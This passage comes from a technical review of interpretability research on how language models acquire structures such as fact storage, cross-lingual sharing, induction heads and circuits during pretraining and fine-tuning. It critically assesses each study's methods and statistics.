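| First learned in another format | Sentence continuation, step 70,000 | Four options, step 113,000 |
| Format to test | Four options | Open question |
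| Format works from | Step 99,000 | Step 85,000 |
| Predicted by | Step 99,000 | Step 113,000 |
| Learned in the tested format | Step 99,000 | Step 283,000 |
| Result | Consistent | Violation |

In the first case, the model has already learned the fact but cannot answer correctly until it learns to handle multiple-choice questions. In the second, it can already handle open questions and pick Vilnius from four cities, but it needs another 170,000 training steps to produce the name without being given options.

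Elhelo and colleagues found violations in 47.9% of the 1,031 combinations of fact and format they could test in the 7-billion-parameter model. The rate was 50.3% in the 32-billion-parameter model. With thresholds looser or stricter than 0.6, the smaller model's rate stayed close to 50%, but the larger model's fell to 33.5% under the strictest one. They excluded 175 failures in which the model had temporarily lost either the fact or the format at the predicted step. Excluding these cases favours co-emergence, since counting them would raise the smaller model's rate to about 55%.

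Violations were less common when the model had learned a fact in a format where it generates the answer. Such facts usually appeared on time in other formats, at rates of 40 to 90% depending on the pair of formats, excluding true-or-false statements. When the model had learned a fact in a format where it discriminates between answers, the rates were only 3 to 42%.

### Does a violation mean separate storage?

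The prediction depends on the premise that storing things together makes them appear together. A model with a single store could violate this premise in at least three ways.

The 25% criterion for a working format is low. At the first checkpoint where four-option questions meet it, the model may still fail on three-quarters of the facts in that format, and some of those failures may occur because the model handles the format poorly. A stricter criterion for the format, separate from the one for facts, would reduce this problem.

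The timing criterion is also strict. A fact that scores 0.59 at the predicted checkpoint and 0.61 at the next counts as a violation, just like a fact the model never learns. It would help to know how many violations disappear if the model gets a few extra checkpoints. Elhelo and colleagues argue that checkpoint spacing hardly matters because they compare the order of events, not exact steps, but a small delay can change the order.

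The asymmetry points to the most serious difficulty. Elhelo and colleagues suggest that recognising Vilnius among four cities takes less knowledge than naming it. If the store held a weak association between Lithuania and Vilnius, the model could pass the easier test first and the harder one much later, after the same association had grown stronger. A weak association less easily explains why facts that the model can already generate often fail to appear in other formats. Either separate storage or a problem with the format explains those cases better.

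They also tested for separate storage statistically. If each fact had one strength and each format one level of difficulty, the log-probability of the right answer would be roughly the sum of the two. A consistent deviation from that sum for particular combinations of fact and format is an interaction. They found an interaction at every checkpoint, and in the final model it accounted for 23% of the variance, compared with 35% for differences between facts.

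Again, a single store can produce the same result. Suppose the model gives a well-known fact a probability of 0.98 with or without answer options, and a little-known fact a probability of 0.9 with options and 0.1 without. The difference between formats is zero for the well-known fact and 2.2 nats for the little-known one. This counts as an interaction, even though one strength per fact would explain all four probabilities. The interaction's share of the variance grew from 4% early in pretraining, partly because the share due to differences between formats fell from 84% to 3%. Relative to the differences between facts, the interaction was as large at the end of the main pretraining run as it was early in pretraining, and about two-thirds as large in the final model, which was tested on one fewer format.

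### Removing a fact from one format

Elhelo and colleagues' strongest evidence comes from interventions. In finished OLMo 2 and Gemma 2 models, they searched for a small set of attention heads and neurons for each combination of fact and format. The search adjusted a mask over all heads and neurons to meet four goals at once:

- Ablating the selected parts makes the model fail on this fact in this format.
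- Patching those parts restores the answer when placeholder letters replace the subject, for example when "France" becomes "xx".
- Neither intervention affects the same fact in other formats, or other facts in the same format.
- The set is as small as possible.

For official languages in OLMo 2 7B, ablation reduced accuracy on the targeted combination by 29 to 89%, depending on the format, and by at most 8% on anything else. Patching restored 69 to 102% of the accuracy lost to the placeholders. The tests used phrasings that were not used in the search. The sets for one fact were not allowed to share parts, but there was almost no overlap without this rule either.

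These results are hard to reconcile with a purely shared store of facts, because damaging it should have affected every format. A partly shared store is still possible, because the search penalised any set of parts that served several formats and so would have avoided a shared store even if the model had one. The search may instead have found parts that connect a store to one kind of question, although they would have to do so for one fact at a time. Researchers could look for shared storage directly by reversing the third goal and searching for parts whose removal erases a fact from all formats but leaves other facts intact.

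Some evidence also suggests that the separation is incomplete. Elhelo and colleagues scored how cleanly they could remove each combination, on a scale where 0 means complete removal with no side effects. Scores averaged 0.11 for formats in which the model generates the answer and 0.21 for those in which it discriminates.

Writing out its reasoning before answering also helped the model compensate for ablation. In one experiment on landmarks, ablating the parts for the format being tested reduced Gemma 2 9B's accuracy by 20 to 72% when it answered directly but by only 12 to 30% when it reasoned first. Ablating the parts for a different format reduced accuracy by at most 8% for direct answers and by 11 to 31% with reasoning. When it reasons, the model apparently recalls a fact in one format and then uses it to answer in another.

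These experiments used different models from the checkpoint study, so they don't show when the separate parts formed. Repeating the search on OLMo 3 checkpoints from before and after a violation could show whether the model acquires new parts when a fact becomes available in another format.

### Sharing between languages

A multilingual model can also use either separate or shared representations for the same content in different languages. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) compared four measures of this sharing in 21 base models. It tracked two of the measures through the training of BLOOM and SmolLM3, using about a thousand sentences translated into ten languages and 10,000 tokens from each language.

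The measure λ is the share of tokens whose activations are more probable under another language's distribution than under their own language's. Each language's distribution is a Gaussian fitted to its activations in a space reduced to the directions that hold 98% of the activations' variance.

Interlingual local overlap (ILO) uses the full activations. For each token, it finds the five most similar tokens from all ten languages. The bridge score $B$ is the share of a language's tokens whose five neighbours include at least three other languages. The reachability score $R$ is the share of the nine other languages that appear among the neighbours of any of its tokens. ILO combines them and averages over languages:

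$$\text{ILO} = \text{average over languages of } \frac{2BR}{B+R}$$

With 10,000 tokens per language, $R$ can easily reach 1, so ILO depends mainly on $B$. If $R$ is 1 and a quarter of the tokens have neighbours from three other languages, ILO is 0.4.

In BLOOM-1b1, which has 1.1 billion parameters, λ rose from 0.13 at step 10,000 to 0.79 at step 100,000, and ILO rose sharply over the same interval. In BLOOM-560M, λ never exceeded 0.26. SmolLM3 already had a λ of 0.81 at its first checkpoint, step 40,000, and a late stage of training on reasoning widened the band with a high λ from 22 layers to 30.

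Holmström and colleagues describe these changes as "abrupt phase transitions", but the checkpoints don't support that description. Steps 10,000 and 100,000 are neighbouring checkpoints in the BLOOM-1b1 series, so the rise could have taken a few hundred steps or all 90,000, about 15% of the steps in the series. The speed of SmolLM3's rise is even less clear, because the rise was over before the first checkpoint. That checkpoint comes less than 1% of the way through the run, but if every step used the same number of tokens, the model had already been trained on about 95 billion.

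Holmström and colleagues warn that the measure itself is another problem. In many models, the activations are anisotropic, meaning that they point in similar directions and vary mostly along a few dimensions. In every model with a high λ, two directions accounted for 98% of the variance at the layer where λ peaked. λ therefore compared languages along only two of more than a thousand dimensions.

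Probes showed that λ can miss differences between languages. In the layers with a high λ, a probe restricted to the two main directions could identify a token's language no better than chance, but a probe on the remaining directions, which λ discards, was right 96 to 99% of the time. The opposite error occurred in XGLM, another multilingual family, where the variance is spread over many directions. XGLM's 4.5-billion-parameter model had a λ of only 0.03, although its ILO of 0.44 was higher than that of any BLOOM model.

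ILO has better support. Holmström and colleagues fine-tuned all 21 models on English examples of five tasks and tested them in other languages. The rank correlation with performance was 0.90 for ILO, 0.52 for λ and 0.14 for CKA. ILO was also the only measure whose correlation remained significant within model families. This doesn't prove that sharing causes better transfer between languages, because the 21 models come from five families and training data could affect both sharing and performance.

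The contrast between the two small BLOOM models nearly disappears when measured by ILO. At the end of training, peak ILO is 0.25 in BLOOM-560M, 0.30 in BLOOM-1b1, and 0.40 in the 7.1-billion-parameter model. Holmström and colleagues place a capacity threshold for sharing between 560 million and 1.1 billion parameters, but ILO increases gradually with size across the BLOOM family. The threshold may therefore apply to the concentration of variance in two directions and not to sharing.

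Instruction tuning had a clearer effect on the smallest model. In BLOOMZ-560M, the instruction-tuned version of BLOOM-560M, peak λ rose from 0.21 to 0.84. Most of that rise could again come from the geometry, because the number of directions needed for 98% of the variance fell from 20 to 2. But ILO also rose, from 0.25 to 0.37, a larger difference than between BLOOM-560M and BLOOM-1b1. The changes were modest in BLOOMZ-7.1B and the instruction-tuned Qwen3 8B.

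Mixed neighbourhoods also don't guarantee that a fact learned in one language is available in another. Elhelo and colleagues cite Liu and others (2025), who traced factual recall in several languages across checkpoints of OLMo 7B. How often a fact occurred in the training data largely predicted whether the model could recall it, and transfer from other languages played a smaller role.

### How the choice of parts can reverse the answer

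Counting MLP blocks instead of neurons can hide a change within one circuit or make two tasks appear to share a circuit. Suppose another task depended on 18 neurons in the same nine MLP blocks as pythia-1b's agreement circuit, but on none of the same neurons. The Jaccard similarity between the two tasks' MLP parts would be 1 if computed over blocks and 0 if computed over neurons. Ablating the nine blocks would damage performance on both tasks, but ablating either set of neurons might damage performance on only one.

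The choice between counting blocks and counting neurons can also reverse a conclusion about training. If a ranking selects nearly all the MLP blocks at every checkpoint, as EAP-IG does in the finished Gemma models, the overlap between tasks will be high from the start and can hardly increase. A researcher counting blocks would conclude that the tasks always used the same components, while one counting neurons in the same checkpoints might find almost no overlap at first and a little more later.

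Overlap between neuron circuits, like overlap between blocks, has to be compared with chance. In Gemma 2 2B, the neuron circuit for addition has about 850 neurons and shares an average of 25 with another task's circuit. Random circuits of the same sizes would share only about 9, so the overlap is above chance even though the Jaccard similarity is below 0.01. The untrained network at step 0 is a second baseline, because any overlap there must come from the architecture, the random weights or the ranking method.

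## What determines when a structure forms

To find out why a structure forms, researchers have to change the training run or move a structure from one checkpoint to another, because the order of events across checkpoints doesn't reveal what caused them.

| Experiment | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Train again with different data or batch sizes | Whether these settings affect if and when a structure forms | Which internal change responds to them |
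| Penalise or reward a structure during training | Whether an ability can develop without that structure | Whether the penalty also harms something else |
| Patch part of a later checkpoint into an earlier one | Whether the earlier model lacked only that part | Why the model learned it at that point |

### Predicting the date of induction heads

Aoyama and colleagues trained models of 50, 125 and 350 million parameters on a billion tokens of English web text. They varied the batch size and the context size, which is the number of tokens in each training sequence. Each run has 30 checkpoints, 11 of them in the first 10 million tokens. To date the onset, they took the highest prefix-matching score at each checkpoint, fitted three straight segments to the curve, and used the point where the first segment ends and the score starts to climb.

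After adding six Pythia models, they had 35 onsets and fitted this equation to them:

$$U = \frac{T}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}, \qquad T = e^{13.26} \approx 574{,}000$$

$U$ is the number of training steps before induction heads start to form, $B$ is the number of sequences in a batch, $C$ is the context size, and $T$ is a fitted constant. Each step processes $BC$ tokens, so the onset in tokens is

$$N = U B C = T\,B^{0.63}\,C^{0.38}$$

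Doubling the batch size makes induction heads form after about 23% fewer steps but 55% more tokens. Model size, from 50 million to 6.9 billion parameters, made no significant difference to when they formed.

For Pythia's batches of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens each, the equation gives about 390 steps, or 0.8 billion tokens. This agrees well with Xu's measurements of Pythia 1B, where the head that eventually became strongest began showing signs of induction between 0.5 and 1.1 billion tokens. But Pythia 1B was one of the 35 models, so this isn't an independent test.

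The reported correlation between predicted and observed onsets, 0.986, makes the equation look more accurate than it is. Both quantities are in tokens, so both contain $B$ and $C$, and they would correlate to some extent even if the step counts were random. Predicting step counts for models left out of the fit is a better test, and there the equation explained 77 to 93% of the variation, which is still a good result. The exponents are less certain. When Aoyama and colleagues repeated six of the settings with three seeds each, the exponent for batch size changed from 0.37 to 0.47. The onsets varied little across seeds, with a standard deviation of 2 to 16% of the step count.

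The equation may not hold for larger batches and contexts. For batches of 4 million tokens, like those of the first OLMo models, it predicts that induction heads start to form after a little over 1 billion tokens, but Xu found three induction heads in OLMo 1B only between 10 and 23 billion. This doesn't refute the equation, which predicts the first rise in the best head, whereas Xu's criterion requires three strong heads. But these batches are about twice as large as any used to fit the equation. Aoyama and colleagues also saw signs that very long contexts delay induction heads, possibly because each head has more positions to search.

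### How much repetition the text needs

Induction heads are useful only if text repeats itself. Aoyama and colleagues measured repetition in two ways. Frequency is the share of tokens that appeared earlier in the sequence. Reliability is the share of those repeated tokens that are followed by the same token as before. In "red cup blue cat red cup blue dog", three of the eight words are repeats, so the frequency is 3/8. The second "red" and "cup" are followed by the same words as before, but the second "blue" is not, so the reliability is 2/3.

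To vary these two properties, the researchers generated text from the word-pair statistics of real English and trained 60 small models, one for each combination of frequency and reliability. The fitted boundary between models with and without strong induction heads was

$$\text{reliability} = 0.156 \times \text{frequency}^{-0.378}$$

For the heads to form, repeated tokens must predict their successor about 37% of the time when their frequency is 10%, and about 89% of the time when it is 1%. This reliability matters more than the number of repeated pairs. The heads formed at a frequency of 10% and a reliability of 50%, but not at a frequency of 50% and a reliability of 10%, although 5% of tokens complete a repeated pair in both cases.

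Repetition alone was not enough for prefix matching to develop. It never appeared in wholly artificial languages where the current token carried no information about the next one, even with both values at 0.9. These experiments show that the data can determine whether the heads form at all, but they are weaker evidence about timing. In natural text, more repetition led to stronger heads but did not significantly affect when they formed. But the correlation between repetition and formation time was −0.64, so there may be an effect that the study had too few runs to establish.

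### Suppressing a structure during training

Another approach is to intervene on the structure directly. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2024), Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues trained BERT-style models, which fill in hidden words using the text on both sides. In normal training, some attention heads abruptly started to attend between grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. The loss dropped steeply at the same time, and the models' grammatical abilities improved afterwards.

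The researchers then added a term to the training loss that penalised or rewarded syntactic attention. Models that could not develop it did worse on grammar, so the researchers concluded that it was necessary for grammatical ability. But suppressing it only briefly, early in training, improved the finished model. They attribute this to competition between syntactic attention and other useful strategies, which can develop while it is suppressed.

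Unlike ablating a finished model, this experiment gives the network time to learn another solution. The network didn't learn an equally good one, which strengthens the evidence that the structure is necessary. But penalizing attention between a verb and its object also hinders any other computation that uses the same connection, so some of the damage may be unrelated to grammar.

The benefit of a brief delay also shows that forming a structure as early as possible isn't always best. Similarly, Aoyama and colleagues found that with batches above 64 sequences, induction heads formed after fewer training steps, but the final loss was worse for the same total number of tokens.

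### Patching attention into an earlier checkpoint

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied sudden gains in Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds per size. The four tasks were repeating a string, finishing a word that had appeared earlier in the prompt, continuing a numbered list, and identifying an indirect object. They tested each task mainly on a single prompt and counted an ability as present when the right token became the most probable one.

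All ten seeds at 160 million parameters and all ten at 410 million learned to repeat the string, but some smaller models never did. Successful models of the same size learned it at different times, and larger models learned it earlier on average. The probability of the right token typically stayed very low, then rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next. Attention patterns suited to the task appeared in the same interval.

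To test whether these patterns were what the earlier checkpoint lacked, the researchers separated where a head attends from what it copies. A head's output is $AV$, where $A$ holds the attention weights and $V$ the information on offer. They took the weights from the first checkpoint that could do the task and put them into the checkpoint before it:

$$A_{\text{early}}V_{\text{early}} \;\longrightarrow\; A_{\text{late}}V_{\text{early}}$$

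They patched one head at a time, leaving everything else in the earlier model unchanged, then patched the 16 heads with the largest effects together. Patching all 16 recovered most of the later checkpoint's performance, and patching fewer recovered less.

The earlier model could therefore already use the relevant information but did not yet direct enough attention to it. In the indirect-object task, for example, one head gave substantial weight to "John" before the gain and most of its weight to "Mary" afterward. If the head copies whatever name it attends to, redirecting its attention is enough to change the answer.

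However, the patched attention weights come from a model that has already learned which tokens to attend to. They depend on the head's queries and keys and on every earlier layer, so the experiment doesn't show which of these had changed. The researchers also chose the heads on the same prompt they used to measure the effect. A stricter test would choose heads on some prompts, patch them on others, and compare the result with patching 16 random heads. There is some evidence that the selection would carry over to other prompts. In seven seeds of Pythia 410M, the top 16 heads for different string-repetition prompts overlapped by 23% on average, compared with about 5% expected by chance, though the figure for individual seeds ranged from 7% to 46%.

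The patch also goes back only one checkpoint, usually 1,000 steps. Patching the same weights into earlier checkpoints would show how long attention had been the only missing part.

Baherwani and colleagues found more direct evidence by changing how small models were trained on artificial tasks. In one task, the model sees 16 random bits and must produce 16 more, each determined by a fixed subset of the first 16. With subsets of eight bits, the model made almost no progress in 10,000 steps. When the researchers biased its attention towards the right bits, it learned the task in under 1,000 steps. The hardest patterns to learn were those that covered about half of the positions, although the paper's title suggests that the sparsest are hardest.

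Longer contexts also made attention patterns harder to learn in these tasks, whereas Aoyama and colleagues found that longer contexts generally led to induction heads in fewer steps. These findings can both be true, because a longer stretch of natural text gives the model more tokens and more repetition at each step but also more positions to search. The effects of model size are harder to reconcile. Size may matter mainly for the smallest models and the harder tasks, since Aoyama and colleagues tested no models below 50 million parameters. Baherwani and colleagues report that even small models learned early to finish a repeated word, the task closest to simple induction.

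### A stable order with variable dates

Although dates vary between seeds, *What do Language Models Learn and When?* finds that different models acquire abilities in a similar order. The paper tests ten models from the Pythia, OLMo and LLM360 families on 91 tasks, and dates each ability to the first checkpoint where accuracy exceeds 80%. The rank correlation between two models' orders averages 0.81 over all 45 pairs and ranges from 0.64 to 0.93. Copying comes first, followed by changes of case, word endings, translation, and finally multi-step arithmetic and other difficult tasks.

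A simple model shows how this is compatible with random dates. Suppose the onset $t$ of an ability in a given run follows

$$\ln t = d + s + e$$

where $d$ is the difficulty of the task, $s$ is the general speed of the run, and $e$ is chance variation specific to that task in that run. A slow run delays every ability by the same factor, which changes all the dates but not their order. Only $e$ can make two abilities swap places. If we treat the rank correlation like an ordinary one, then

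$$\rho \approx \frac{\sigma_d^2}{\sigma_d^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

where $\sigma_d$ and $\sigma_e$ are the standard deviations of $d$ and $e$. A correlation of 0.81 gives a $\sigma_e$ of about half of $\sigma_d$. If one standard deviation in difficulty changes the date by a factor of five, one standard deviation of chance variation changes it by a factor of about two. An ability could easily arrive at 20 billion tokens in one run and 40 billion in another while the overall order stayed much the same.

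This shows that the two findings can coexist, but not that they do in the same models. One study compares seeds on four tasks, while the other compares single runs of different models on 91 tasks. Researchers could test both findings at once by running the 91 tasks on the PolyPythias. If both hold, only tasks with similar average dates should change order between seeds.

The correlation of 0.81 also depends on how the paper ranks unlearned tasks and defines onset. It puts every task that a model never learns into one group at the end of the order, so two models agree about a task if both fail it. The correlation falls to about 0.5 if onset means reaching a fixed fraction of the model's own best accuracy. The paper attributes this drop to weak models, which can reach that fraction early while still doing the task badly. That is reasonable, but it means that the shared order is the order in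 which models reach a given level of competence, which may differ from the order in which the underlying structures start to form.

### Is 54 out of 76 strong evidence?

*What do Language Models Learn and When?* also tests whether composite tasks emerge after their parts. One composite task is to turn "run" into "RUNNING", which combines forming the "-ing" form with converting to capitals. In 54 of 76 cases, the composite emerged no earlier than either of its parts. In 19 it came before one part, and in 3 before both. (The paper lists only 38 composite tasks and does not explain how it arrives at 76 cases.)

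If a composite and its two parts had random, distinct dates, the composite would come last a third of the time, or in about 25 of 76 cases. The observed count of 54 is well above that, but much of the difference may have other explanations.

Some cases were almost certain to pass the test. Twelve of the 38 composites end by reversing the letters of a word, and according to the paper, models usually scored zero on such tasks throughout training. A composite that a model never learns goes into the last group, so it cannot come before its parts. If these tasks make up the same share of the 76 cases, they contribute 24 automatic successes. That leaves 30 successes in 52 cases, or 58%, compared with 17 expected by chance. Ties also count as successes, and they are likely because the checkpoints are about 20 billion tokens apart.

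Composites are also harder because the model has to get more than one thing right. If it forms the ending correctly 80% of the time and capitalises correctly 80% of the time, independently, it gets both right only 64% of the time. To pass the 80% threshold on the composite, it needs about 89% on each part. The composite would therefore pass the threshold later than its parts even if the model learned it separately and never reused them.

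A fairer comparison would pair each composite task with two unrelated simple tasks that the model learns at about the same time as the composite's real parts. If the composite followed these just as often, the order would reflect difficulty rather than the composite's dependence on its parts. A better test would be to withhold examples of one part from the training data and see whether the model learns the composite later.

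The result is therefore good evidence that composites tend to come late, but weak evidence that their parts are prerequisites. Models can also solve some composites without one of the parts. For instance, a model can give the first letter of the Spanish for "hello" without knowing the word "hola", because the English word starts with the same letter.

The paper offers some further evidence that related tasks develop together. It predicts a composite task's accuracy curve from the curves of tasks with similar internal representations, and these predictions explain 68 to 84% of the variation, depending on the model. When it uses only simple tasks, the average error rises from about 11 to 24 percentage points. The method needs the other tasks' accuracy at the same point in training, so it cannot forecast accuracy in advance.

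### A theory of stages

*Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models* (Parley, 2026) approaches the problem mathematically, using an artificial grammar with three levels and eight symbols at each level. Randomly chosen rules expand each symbol into two or three symbols on the level below, and the lowest level forms a sentence. The model must predict the last token of the sentence from all the tokens before it.

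At first, the model uses only the two preceding tokens, $a$ and $b$. If the last three tokens come from a single three-symbol rule, the missing token $c$ must complete a permitted triple $abc$. There are eight possible tokens and a quarter of all triples are permitted, so on average two candidates remain. With $v$ symbols and a permitted share $f$, the loss is

$$L = \ln(vf) = \ln 2 \approx 0.69$$

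compared with $\ln 8 \approx 2.08$ for guessing. But $b$ and $c$ could instead come from a two-symbol rule, which has two candidates of its own. From $a$ and $b$ alone, the model cannot tell which rule applies, and the loss is higher:

$$L = \ln(vf) + (1-f)\ln 2 \approx 1.21$$

The measured loss first levels off close to this value. Once the model learns to recognise the group of three tokens before the last group, it can tell where the last group begins, which lowers the loss to about 0.69. The loss falls further as the model identifies symbols at higher levels of the grammar and uses them to rule out candidates. In probes at four checkpoints, the hidden symbol needed for each stage became readable by the time the model reached that stage.

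Parley derives the loss at each plateau and identifies the information the model needs to leave it. The model learns local statistics before deeper structure largely because, in the chosen grammar, more distant information correlates more weakly with the last token. Natural language has no such neat levels. The theory also doesn't calculate how much data each stage requires, so it cannot predict when each stage will occur. The induction-head equation does predict timing, but it has no derivation.

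### Does a wider range of operations increase sharing?

Some of these experiments suggest that more varied training data can change how a model organises its computation. Parley trained a three-layer model on sentences that all had the same tree structure, and it worked up the grammar one level per layer. Models trained on varied trees represented the highest-level symbols by the middle layer and used the remaining layers to refine the prediction. But these models had six or twelve layers, because three were not enough to master the task, so some of the difference may come from depth.

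Baherwani and colleagues trained 160-million-parameter models on artificial sequences before natural text. The models learned to finish repeated words earlier, even counting the extra training tokens, but showed no consistent gain on numbered lists. The researchers consider these results preliminary because they used only four seeds.

Neither experiment tests whether varied data makes several tasks depend on a shared state. One could test this by varying the number of operations while keeping the number of training tokens fixed. Each task prompt would mention a quantity, as in "Ana has seven pears". Two operations, such as doubling the quantity and saying whether it is odd, would appear equally often in every run. The remaining task examples would involve one other operation on the quantity in some runs and thirty in others. Control runs would instead use thirty operations that don't involve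 the quantity, such as answering questions about names. Each condition would need several runs because onsets vary by seed.

At each checkpoint, the researchers would use only the doubling task to locate the representation of the quantity. They would then replace "seven" with "four" in that representation and ask the model whether the quantity is odd. If both operations use the same representation, the answer should change from yes to no.

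The idea that a wider range of operations leads to a shared state would gain support if this transfer were stronger with thirty operations on the quantity than with one, and stronger than in the control group, by more than the variation between seeds. The models would need equal accuracy on both test tasks for this comparison. The idea would lose support if transfer did not increase at equal accuracy, or if it increased as much in the control group, because variety in general would then explain the increase rather than the number of operations that use the quantity. Greater overlap in heads or neurons would not be enough, since the same parts can encode different tasks separately. If transfer were already nearly complete with one extra operation, the experiment would have to be rerun with a harder case.

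## Structure that appears during fine-tuning

Researchers often detect a structure in a fine-tuned model that they did not find in the base model, the pretrained model it came from. This could have happened in four ways:

- Built. The base model lacked the structure, and tuning created it.
- Strengthened. The base model had a weak version, and tuning made it stronger.
- Connected. The base model had the structure, but its output did not depend on it until tuning linked the two.
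- Format only. The base model already used the structure, but not with the prompt format of the test. Tuning taught it the format.

*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) makes a similar distinction for behaviour. Elicitation makes behaviours that the base model can already produce more reliable, while creation extends what it can produce. According to the paper, either could explain a better score after tuning. Researchers must also test the base model to tell the four explanations apart.

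| Explanation | Base model, base-style prompt | Base model, few-shot prompt | Patching between checkpoints | Learning speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built | No behaviour and no trace of the structure | Little improvement | Base activations remove the behaviour from the tuned model | As slow as in a control model that never had the structure |
| Strengthened | Weak behaviour that depends on the same parts | Clear improvement | Tuned activations improve the base model when patched into the same parts | Faster than the control |
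| Connected | Structure present, but ablating it has no effect | Little improvement, unless the examples supply the link | A direction from the base model changes the tuned model's output but not the base model's | Faster than the control |
| Format only | Behaviour present | Full performance once the examples show the format | Exchanging the parts makes little difference | A few examples on any subject are enough |

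A base-style prompt is plain text for the model to continue, without the markers that separate the user's turns from the assistant's. A few-shot prompt adds worked examples. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) shows how these examples can strengthen a weak circuit without changing any weights. With one example, a model followed an ABA pattern, in which the last item repeats the first, 17% of the time. Patching in the circuit's activations from a prompt with ten examples raised the rate to 88%.

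None of the four tests is conclusive alone. A model may solve a few-shot task with general mechanisms such as induction heads, so success doesn't prove that it had a structure specific to that task. A simple new structure may form quickly, and fine-tuning can do several of these things at once.

### Patching between a base model and its tuned version

Both models run on the same input, and a component's activation in one model replaces its activation in the other, as in the experiments that moved attention weights between Pythia checkpoints.

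This works only if the two models share a coordinate system, because later layers read information from particular directions. Suppose tuning rotated the direction for plural nouns by an angle θ. The base model's later layers would then pick up only cos θ of the signal in the tuned activation, which is 94% at 20 degrees, half at 60 degrees and nothing at 90. A base model and its tuned version usually share most of their coordinates, as neighbouring checkpoints in pretraining do.

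*Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models* (2025) approximates the change in a weight matrix as

$$W_{\text{post}} \approx (UQ)(\alpha\Sigma)(VQ)^\top$$

where $U\Sigma V^\top$ is the singular value decomposition of the base matrix, $\alpha$ is a scaling factor and $Q$ is a rotation. If $Q$ is large, direct patching could fail even though the structure has survived. A useful control is to patch activations for a task that both models do equally well. If that fails too, the coordinates have probably changed.

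A successful patch can also mislead. If the patched component already carries the answer, the patch simply hands the answer to the other model.

### The same circuit, used better

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham et al., 2024) introduced this kind of patching to study entity tracking. Its prompts describe the contents of seven boxes ("The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q") and end with an unfinished sentence such as "Box F contains the". The paper compared Llama-7B with three fine-tuned versions. Two of these were fine-tuned only on arithmetic, yet both became much better at the box task.

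The researchers found a circuit of 72 attention heads in Llama-7B, which fall into four groups. Structure-reader heads collect information where the prompt first mentions the box. Position-detector heads use this information to compute the correct object's position in the prompt, and position-transmitter heads carry that position to the final token. Value-fetcher heads then attend to the object and copy it to the output.

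They tested the same 72 heads in each tuned model, replacing all other heads' outputs with averages and leaving the MLP blocks intact.

| Model | Tuned on | Accuracy, whole model | Accuracy, 72 base heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | (base model) | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | User conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, through small added matrices | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% |

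Random sets of heads scored at most 1%. In Goat-7B, the original heads account for 7 of the 16 points gained, and the rest requires other heads. A separate search in the two arithmetic models found circuits of 175 heads. These contain nearly all of the original 72 heads, but their Jaccard similarity to the original circuit is at most 72/175, or 0.41, because they are so much larger. The additional heads perform the same functions as the original ones.

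To locate the improvement, Prakash and colleagues patched each group's activations from the arithmetic models into Llama-7B. Patching the value-fetcher heads alone raised its accuracy to that of the tuned models, but these heads carry the object's name, so patching them supplies the answer. The result for the position-transmitter heads is more informative because they carry only a position. Patching them also improved accuracy substantially, so Llama-7B's own value-fetcher heads could use the better position information. This is good evidence that tuning strengthened the circuit, though for only one task and one base model.

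### A thin change over surviving abilities

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) studied whether an ability that seems to vanish during fine-tuning is really gone. They pretrained small transformers to count how often a given letter occurs in a string, then fine-tuned them to count only "b". In some of the fine-tuning data, "b" always occurred exactly once more than "a", so a model could succeed by counting "a" and adding one.

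When "b" had been rare in pretraining, tuned models often took this shortcut and stopped counting "a" correctly. But when models were tuned with a small learning rate, removing 5 to 15 neurons restored the original ability and damaged the new one. Jain and colleagues call this kind of small, localised change from fine-tuning a "wrapper". Probes could still read the number of "a"s from the tuned models' activations.

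In the revival experiments, the tuned models were trained to count "a" again. Models that had seen "b" often enough in pretraining recovered in 100 to 1,000 steps, and those that had hardly seen it took about 3,000. A control model, pretrained to count "b" instead of "a", needed 4,500 steps and a higher learning rate.

The experiment was repeated with models that write children's stories. These models were pretrained on stories with plot twists, tuned to avoid twists, and then trained to write them again. The table shows the share of stories with a twist for the tuning method that suppressed twists most.

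| Model | Before retraining | 30 steps | 300 steps | 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned twists, then tuned to avoid them | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Control, pretrained without twists | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

Nearly all the percentages in the full results are rounded multiples of 1/16, so each probably comes from only 16 stories, and the difference between 9 out of 16 and 5 out of 16 could be chance. The loss is stronger evidence, because it fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level the control never reached.

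When a structure first appears after tuning, researchers can use the same design to check whether the base model acquires it faster than a control without the relevant pretraining. Tuning does not always produce a wrapper, however, since Jain and colleagues found that a higher learning rate could change the underlying computation when the tuning data offered no shortcut.

### Knowledge, truthfulness and refusal

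In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared base models with models tuned through either supervised fine-tuning alone or a full assistant pipeline. They mainly studied Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B.

To study factual knowledge, they patched activations from a true statement into a run on a false one, such as "The city of Seattle is in France", and mapped the layers and tokens where this made "TRUE" more probable. In the Llama family, the maps for base and tuned models correlated at 0.979 or higher. This is weaker evidence than it seems that tuning leaves the storage of facts unchanged, because values in the lower half of each map's range are set to zero. The remaining high values are mostly at the subject, the object and the last token, where almost any model that can do the task would have to process the statement.

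In patching experiments between the two models, the base model's activations nearly always worked in the tuned model, but the tuned model's activations often failed in the base model. If tuning had only rotated the representations, patching would have weakened the signal equally in both directions. Du and colleagues conclude that the old representations still work after tuning, and that tuning also develops new ones.

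The truthfulness direction, which separates true statements from false ones, hardly changed during fine-tuning. A probe trained on the base Llama model's activations scored within four percentage points of the tuned models' own probes on six datasets. Adding the base model's direction to the tuned models' activations also switched their answers about as well as adding the tuned models' own directions.

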